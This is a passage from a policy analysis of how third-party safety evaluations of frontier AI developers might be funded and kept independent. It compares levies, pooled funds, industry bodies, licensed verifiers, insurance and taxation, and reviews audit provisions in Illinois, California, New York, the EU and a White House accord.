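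Meta also complained, reasonably, that the fee was unfair. The fee can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable companies pay more to make up for it. An AI levy with the same limit would exempt any developer that was losing money, even one with the most dangerous models. A legislature would do better to base the levy on revenue or computing, and to put the formula in the law itself, which would leave companies less to challenge.

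### A levy on three developers

Suppose a law requires three developers to provide $300 million a year for evaluation. Developer A has $60 billion in yearly revenue from AI, B has $30 billion and C has $10 billion. C has few customers but does a lot of research, so it uses a quarter of the three companies' combined computing power.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | $60 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
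| Levy based on revenue (0.3%) | $180 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Share of the computing | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Levy based on computing | $120 million | $105 million | $75 million |
| Computing levy as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.75% |

A revenue levy is easier to pay, but A would supply 60% of the fund. A computing levy would cut A's share to 40% and charge C more for building powerful models that hardly anyone buys yet. That seems right if the aim is to make developers pay for the risks they create, since a model can be dangerous before it is released or earns anything. Basing half the levy on each would put A's share at 50%.

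Developers could evade both measures. A company that sells advertising as well as AI could report most of the income from an AI search engine as advertising. Computing is harder for an outsider to measure, particularly when a developer rents it from several suppliers. A developer could also use better methods to train a more dangerous model with the same amount of computing. An authority would need the power to inspect the accounts and computing records of developers and their suppliers.

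Suppose six qualified teams do the evaluations for $40 million a year each, and a public body assigns two teams to each developer by lot. This costs $240 million and leaves $60 million for repeating some of the work and building a reserve. The fund spends $80 million on examining C, even though C pays only $30 million under the revenue levy. That is appropriate if C's models are as dangerous as A's, because the amount of evaluation should depend on the risk, regardless of who supplies the money.

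A team that examines A has a one-in-three chance of drawing A again, whatever it wrote in its report, so it can't gain future work by being lenient. Like every other team, it gets 60% of its money from A, but A can't withhold that money. In a voluntary fund, A could leave and reduce the total from $300 million to $120 million, enough for only three teams. Under the levy, A would owe the money as a debt. If A refused to pay while it fought the bill in court, the $60 million would replace its payments for four months.

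Drawing lots every year would waste much of what the teams had learned, so each assignment should probably last about three years. Someone would also need to check the teams' work. The assigned auditors in Gujarat faced repeat inspections, so their results don't show that a lottery would be enough by itself.

Because of its size, A would still have the most reason to lobby for a lower rate. Cutting the levy by a tenth would save A $18 million a year and C only $3 million. The law could protect the fund by fixing the rate for several years at a time.

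### An industry body like FINRA

American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees more than 3,000 firms. It spends over $1 billion a year, funded mostly by fees and charges on the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and must approve its rules. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong, so it can't refuse to pay without leaving the business.

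FINRA also shows the limits of the model. In 2009 a special committee of its board examined why it had failed to stop Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit. The committee found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Dependence on Stanford's fees can't explain the failure, since they would have been a tiny part of FINRA's income.

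In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would give it their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, so it could test them for dangerous abilities. Hassabis thought the funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency, closer to the one that regulates aircraft, that could block releases from its first day.

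The Trump administration considered a plan like Hassabis's that month, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. According to a report described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies haven't explained how it would enforce the standards.

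Without government backing, this body would lack what gives FINRA its power, because no equivalent of the SEC would review its rules and no law would make developers join. A company that objected to a rule could leave and keep selling its models. The body would therefore be closer to the Frontier Model Forum's fund than to FINRA. Its power to certify auditors is a particular concern because developers could influence which auditors qualified, even if they couldn't choose their own.

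Smaller companies have another reason to worry, which is that safety requirements could favor their largest competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A requirement that costs every company $20 million a year would take 0.03% of the revenue of a company with $60 billion and 20% of the revenue of one with $100 million. The large companies could sincerely believe in such a rule and still benefit from it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

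FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry has. Nguyen and colleagues note a lasting worry that those representatives' interests can shift over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities. They suggest instead that AI companies' money could pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what counts as safe, and that organizations with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. This division is sensible because outsiders can check a tool more easily than a standard. Someone else would still have to pay for the standards, which would cost far less than the testing.

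### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses. The government sets targets, such as a maximum level of some risk, and the private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. A regulator that lets its clients miss a target can lose its license.

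Competition among verifiers could produce better methods than a government would write into law, and a threat to revoke a verifier's license is stronger than a threat to its reputation. But the government has to detect that a verifier is failing before it can revoke the license. It can count deaths in car crashes and compare them with a target, but a lenient verifier of AI models could keep its license for years because nothing had gone wrong yet.

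In the bills based on this approach, developers would typically both select and pay their verifiers, as AI Frontiers points out. California's SB 813, which failed, would also have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. This protection would have made certification much more valuable, as rules based on credit ratings did for AAA ratings, and given developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier. Gujarat's ordinary system also let factories choose among state-certified auditors, so they too could look for a lenient one.

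Supporters disagree about how much of this should be a market. Fathom, a nonprofit that wrote model legislation for such verifiers, calls in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* for mandatory verification of catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for ordinary harm to people and property. It leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several, but considers competition a more natural fit for the voluntary part. With a single verifier, companies couldn't shop for favorable results, but the verifier might become slow or complacent. Several verifiers with assigned clients would keep some variety, and the government could still compare their work. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies pay verifiers but not choose them, which would fix the main defect while keeping licensing.

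### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to insure against the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would examine the developer, or hire an evaluator to, before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when victims claimed, whereas a paid evaluator that makes the same mistake may lose nothing. An insurer also has a reason to keep checking after it signs the contract, and to charge less when a developer improves its safeguards.

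Insurers may even invest in safety that their customers would neglect. An article from LawAI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbors as well as the owner. An insurer that covers the whole street takes into account the benefit to neighbors that an individual owner ignores. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would similarly gain from research that made all their models safer.

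However, the worst losses could exceed what any insurer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. Society's expected yearly loss is $10 million from the smaller accident and $1 billion from the larger one, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million for each. It therefore bears about 2% of the total and has little reason to spend money preventing the larger accident, which accounts for most of the expected loss.

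Nuclear power offers a partial answer. Each American plant carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This raises the total to roughly $16 billion and gives every owner a reason to care about its competitors' safety. With only a handful of frontier developers, the same system would raise less unless each contributed much more. The public would bear any loss above the total, as it would for a nuclear accident.

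Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government program for AI disasters that would be part insurance and part levy. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used, adjusted for better training methods, and some of the money could fund safety research. The government could charge for losses too large for a private insurer to consider, but it would have to estimate those losses without any past claims.

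AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put money into a separate account and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happened. The cash for victims would already be set aside, whereas an insurer may not have it when it's needed. Investors would want good information about the risk and might pay for evaluations to get it. They would also have a reason to argue after a disaster that it didn't meet the definition.

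Private insurers are currently more interested in leaving this market than in policing it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't tell which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed good ways to verify customers' security.

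This weakens the case for using insurance to create a market for evaluation. Insurers need trustworthy evaluations before they can set sensible prices, so someone may have to fund the evaluators first. An insurer's findings are also normally private, so the public might learn that a developer was insured but not that its monitoring had failed.

### Paying from general taxation

If taxpayers fund a public institute, developers play no part in paying its evaluators. The legislature sets the budget, and the institute hires the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute works this way. A developer can't reduce that budget by refusing to cooperate, but it can deny the institute access to its unreleased models unless a law requires the developer to provide it.

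Public money can be less stable than industry money. The EPA nearly halved its main grants to the Health Effects Institute in a year when industry's contributions hardly changed. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign competitors may also not want to hear that their models are unsafe, and it can cut the budget or change the mission of the public institute that tests them. Developers can lobby for such changes, which costs them much less than paying for the evaluations would.

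General taxation also charges the wrong people. A nurse who never uses AI helps pay for checks on a product that other people profit from. In the American nuclear system, Congress sets the regulator's budget and the companies it regulates cover most of it. An AI institute could be funded the same way, with taxes covering a small share for work that benefits everyone, such as developing better tests. It would still be vulnerable to politics, but developers would pay most of the cost.

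### Problems that money won't solve

A lottery works only if enough teams are eligible. In the example, each developer gets two of the six teams. If two teams have conflicts of interest with developer A, and A successfully objects to two more because they lack some specialist skill, the remaining two are assigned to A automatically. A might then have chosen its evaluators through its objections. The public body should therefore judge objections itself and publish its reasons. It could also pay to train new teams, since a guaranteed levy would make evaluation a safer career. In the meantime, Nguyen and colleagues want developers to lend technical staff to help build shared testing tools. They also want rules to keep evaluators from treating the job as a step toward working for a developer.

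None of these payments buys access unless the law or the contract provides it. A developer could pay its levy on time and then give evaluators a slow connection, an old model and two short interviews. A $1 million fine wouldn't matter to a company with $60 billion in revenue, so the penalty for obstruction has to be more severe. Letting the authority delay a model's release until the evaluators had seen it would be much more effective, although the authority could abuse that power.

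Foreign developers are harder to charge. A country can make a levy a condition of selling AI services to its residents, as the EU does with its fee on American and Chinese platforms. But a foreign company that publishes a model for anyone to download may earn nothing in that country and have no office there. The fund could still download and test the model, as METR has done with Chinese models, but domestic developers would have to cover the cost while their competitor paid nothing, and nobody could force the foreign developer to open its records. Governments could reduce these problems by recognizing each other's evaluations and sharing the costs, though allies may not trust a body that American companies pay for.

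Contributors may also end up running the fund that was supposed to be independent of them, even without a majority on the board. They know the most about the technology, they can afford to send people to every meeting, and a public board member may hope to work for one of them later. Reserving most seats for outsiders helps only if those outsiders have their own technical staff, can't take a job with a contributor for some years after they leave the board, and don't rely on contributors to nominate their successors.

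The arrangements below assume that nobody has added further protections, such as assigned verifiers in a licensing system.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount? | Who selects the evaluator? | Who can stop the money? | What if one developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with safeguards | The developer and evaluator | The developer | The developer, when the term ends | It goes without an evaluation |
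| Voluntary pooled fund | The contributors | The fund's administrator | Each contributor, for its own share | The fund shrinks or the others pay more |
| Levy with evaluators drawn by lot | The legislature | A lottery run by a public body | The legislature | It owes a debt and may face penalties |
| Industry body with FINRA's powers | The body, under government supervision | The body | The body or the government | It can't do business |
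| Industry body without government backing | The member companies | The body, or developers from its certified list | Any member, by leaving | It loses the body's approval |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer and verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, by switching verifiers | It breaks the law if verification is compulsory, or otherwise loses the benefits |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, in competition with others | The insurer | The developer, by switching insurers | It can't operate legally |
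| General taxation | The legislature | A public institute | The legislature | The budget is safe, but access may not be |

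## What do laws and official agreements require?

Most ways of stopping developers from choosing their own evaluators require a law. Legislators have begun to regulate frontier AI, but none of the laws below gives that choice to anyone else. Illinois has gone furthest by requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. The European Union asks for outside evaluations in a voluntary code, and six companies made a similar but unenforceable pledge at the White House.

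### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley (2026), a law firm, says the act moves from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work, and compares it to the audits under Europe's Digital Services Act.

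The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they have met these and related requirements. The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

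The developer picks the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, but no public body certifies this in advance. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve, and it doesn't prevent a developer from replacing one that was too strict.

The act's only rules on payment are that a developer "may compensate" the auditor and may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. An auditor could work for nothing, or a foundation could cover its costs. But a developer that finds nobody willing to work unpaid has to pay, because the act requires an audit. In practice this is a duty to fund scrutiny, though the act sets no minimum amount. Gujarat's factories had a similar duty, and some met it by buying audits for much less than a proper one cost.

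Illinois's act treats an auditor as independent mainly if neither the auditor nor the developer has "a financial interest in the other party". The act doesn't define the phrase. It can't include the audit fee, which the act allows, but it could cover only shares and loans or other business as well. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might therefore be allowed under the narrow reading but not the broad one. The rule applies to the auditing organization, not to the individuals who work for it. The audit report must disclose individuals' conflicts, so someone discussing a job with the developer could apparently work on the audit as long as the report disclosed it. The act also doesn't bar an auditor partly owned by one of the developer's competitors.

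### What the auditor checks and who reads it

Illinois requires developers to be audited, but the auditor checks compliance, which is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. If a developer's framework commits it to testing whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor must find out whether the developer ran the tests. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the tests were good enough to detect the danger, or run better ones. Illinois doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. The framework has to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer could apparently satisfy this by explaining that it rarely uses them.

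The developer also writes much of the standard it is judged against. A company that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. Facebook's auditor had a similar problem when it used Meta's own definition of "frequently".

Two parts of the audit go further. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. It must also consider the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is in the section it audits. This could matter in cases like the one METR found at Anthropic, where the public report gave a lower estimate of the speedup from AI than the private report did. An auditor who saw both would have to ask whether the public statement was misleading enough to break the law. The developer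 would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

The law guarantees the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. This is much better than relying on the developer to grant access voluntarily. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention private interviews with staff or experiments on unreleased models, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that the general right to materials covers it.

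Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. This rule is stricter than the terms of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. However, trade secrets can include much of what outsiders most want to know, and the developer writes its own explanation of each redaction. The Illinois act also doesn't give auditors the right, which METR had, to tell readers whether findings relied on redacted material.

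State officials may not see the full report either. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and the act lets it leave the permitted redactions in place even when they ask for access. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the redacted part.

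The publication rule makes it harder for a developer to choose among finished reports, because it can't simply withhold an unfavorable one. The developer could still replace an auditor before the report is finished. Listed American companies must announce a change of financial auditor, but SB 315 has no equivalent rule.

### A fine and a fee

The maximum fine for skipping an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer that skipped five in a row would owe at most $13 million. A large developer that cared only about money might skip the audits and pay the fines, but most would also worry about state lawsuits and what customers would think.

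SB 315 also imposes a small levy. Large developers must pay their share of the state agency's costs of administering the act, and they may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without paying. If the fees fall short one year, the agency can recover the deficit later. The levy does not pay for the audits that the act also requires.

The Illinois act will let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster notes that the corresponding provisions in California and New York have no such condition. The condition makes the Illinois act harder to weaken through federal rules, although a federal law could still override it.

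### How California and New York dropped their audits

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois's law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, so the three laws should cover roughly the same companies. But neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

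Both states require large developers to publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards. A developer can meet this requirement by describing what it does, whether it hires a rigorous evaluator or a friendly consultant. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so neither sets rules on the evaluator's fee, independence, access or right to publish. A developer that does hire one decides these terms by contract.

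Earlier bills in both states would have required more. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, the first version covered whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster but not safety reporting. A later version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, even though the state's working group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits.

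New York's bill went through a similar change. One of the four parts of Assemblymember Alex Bores's original plan was a third-party review of each developer's safety plan. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the bill as introduced would have made large developers hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, but an amendment removed this. The governor then negotiated further changes, which cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also added a charge on large developers to fund the state office that oversees the act. Like Illinois, New York therefore makes developers pay for a regulator, but it doesn't make them pay for evaluation.

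Josephine Schwab, an AI governance researcher, wants New York to restore outside assessment in a stronger form. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, she objects to letting developers pick their assessors and decide whether to rehire them, even with conflict-of-interest rules. She proposes that an independent body accredit assessors, and would let developers choose unaccredited ones only during a transition of perhaps 18 months. Under her proposal, confidentiality agreements could not keep findings from regulators.

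Her assessors would do four jobs:

- check whether the developer follows its framework
- repeat its tests of what the model can do
- attack its safeguards
- judge whether the framework is adequate in the first place

Illinois clearly requires only the first. Schwab thinks the last may matter most and admits it is the hardest, because nobody has an authoritative standard for an adequate framework. She would make the assessment compulsory anyway and have regulators write minimum criteria afterward. That might push regulators to act, but until then auditors would have to invent their own criteria, and a developer could look for an auditor whose criteria it liked.

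Accreditation would also solve less of the problem than Schwab suggests, because developers could still choose among accredited assessors, as Gujarat's factories chose among certified auditors. Her objection to developers' influence over future work is a reason to have someone else assign the assessor. Accreditation makes that easier but doesn't accomplish it.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves. A voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, adds further commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they are obeying the act, while others have to show this another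 way.

Under the safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks are already known to be acceptable. This could cover a smaller version of an existing model. The second is for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer using this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

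The second exception is understandable, because few organizations can do this work and a strict rule might stop a small company from releasing anything. But it weakens the incentive to pay well. The code doesn't set a fee or specify who pays the evaluator, so a developer that commissions an evaluation would normally pay for it unless the evaluator refuses the money. A company that offered too little money or unattractive terms might get no suitable applicants. It could then use the exception if it persuaded the EU's AI Office, which oversees the act, that it had made a real effort.

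Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help, and the office may provide support or resources. This is the only part of the code that could lead to public funding for evaluation. Such help makes sense for a small developer that would otherwise spend much of its revenue on a test, but the largest developers will probably account for most of the evaluation work.

To qualify under the code, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, have adequate information security, and agree to protect confidential information. None of these qualifications concerns financial or other business ties to the developer. The code does more to protect evaluators' working conditions, requiring developers to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, and prohibiting developers from storing and analyzing their test runs without permission.

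Separate rules cover models already on the market. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Developers have to provide only access, not money, but the right to publish is much firmer than anything METR or Transluce got from OpenAI this year. These rules apply only after release, so they don't cover models that developers use only internally.

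The EU also has stronger enforcement powers than Illinois. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the AI Act. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The fine is for breaking the act rather than the code, so showing that a signatory had skipped an outside evaluation would not be enough. In some circumstances, the act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts, whom the developer doesn't choose, to do it. This power is for investigating particular cases, not for routinely checking every model.

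### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

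The fourth layer is useful because an outsider's report would reach people above the managers who run the controls. If the committee also hired the outsider, the arrangement would resemble American financial auditing since 2002. The accord as reported lets each company decide who does the hiring. It also has no reported terms on who pays the outsider, what would make it independent, what it may see or whether the public will see its findings. By default, the company will choose the outsider, negotiate the terms and pay any fee. Anthropic could count both METR, which refuses its money, and Accenture, its business partner, toward its pledge.

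The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text acknowledges that legislators may eventually make the measures law.

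The accord has some value. Six competitors, including Meta and xAI, have publicly accepted that their own checks aren't enough, and a legislator who wants to make outside scrutiny compulsory can now quote them. But a company that ignored its pledge would face no fine, and because companies have no duty to publish, outsiders might not notice for a long time.

### Who pays by default

| | Illinois SB 315 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
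|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside scrutiny compulsory? | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No, only a description of how the developer uses third parties | For signatories, with two exceptions | No, a voluntary pledge |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, by default |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not according to the results | No rule | No rule on fees, but free access to some released models | No reported rule |
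| What does independence mean? | No financial interest in each other | No rule | Not defined by money or other business; qualifications cover skill, security and confidentiality | No reported definition |
| What can the outsider see? | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer allows | Adequate access, information and time | No reported guarantee |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report | The developer's own account | Protected publication of findings on released models | No reported guarantee |

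Only Illinois comes close to imposing a legal duty to fund outside scrutiny of individual developers, and a cheap audit might satisfy that duty. Signatories to the European code have a weaker duty because they can leave the code or use an exception. The charges in Illinois and New York are firmer obligations, but they fund only the regulator.

Wherever these laws and agreements call for an outside reviewer, they allow the issuer-pays model, in which the developer pays the reviewer. Illinois bans payment that depends on results, but a developer there will still be able to change auditors every year, much as bond issuers could take their next deal to another rating agency.

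The Illinois act doesn't require developers to use that freedom. A developer could let a separate body name a qualified auditor, sign a multi-year contract that it can't cancel because of an audit finding, and pay through a common fund. This would appear to satisfy the act as long as the developer formally retained the auditor and had an audit every year.
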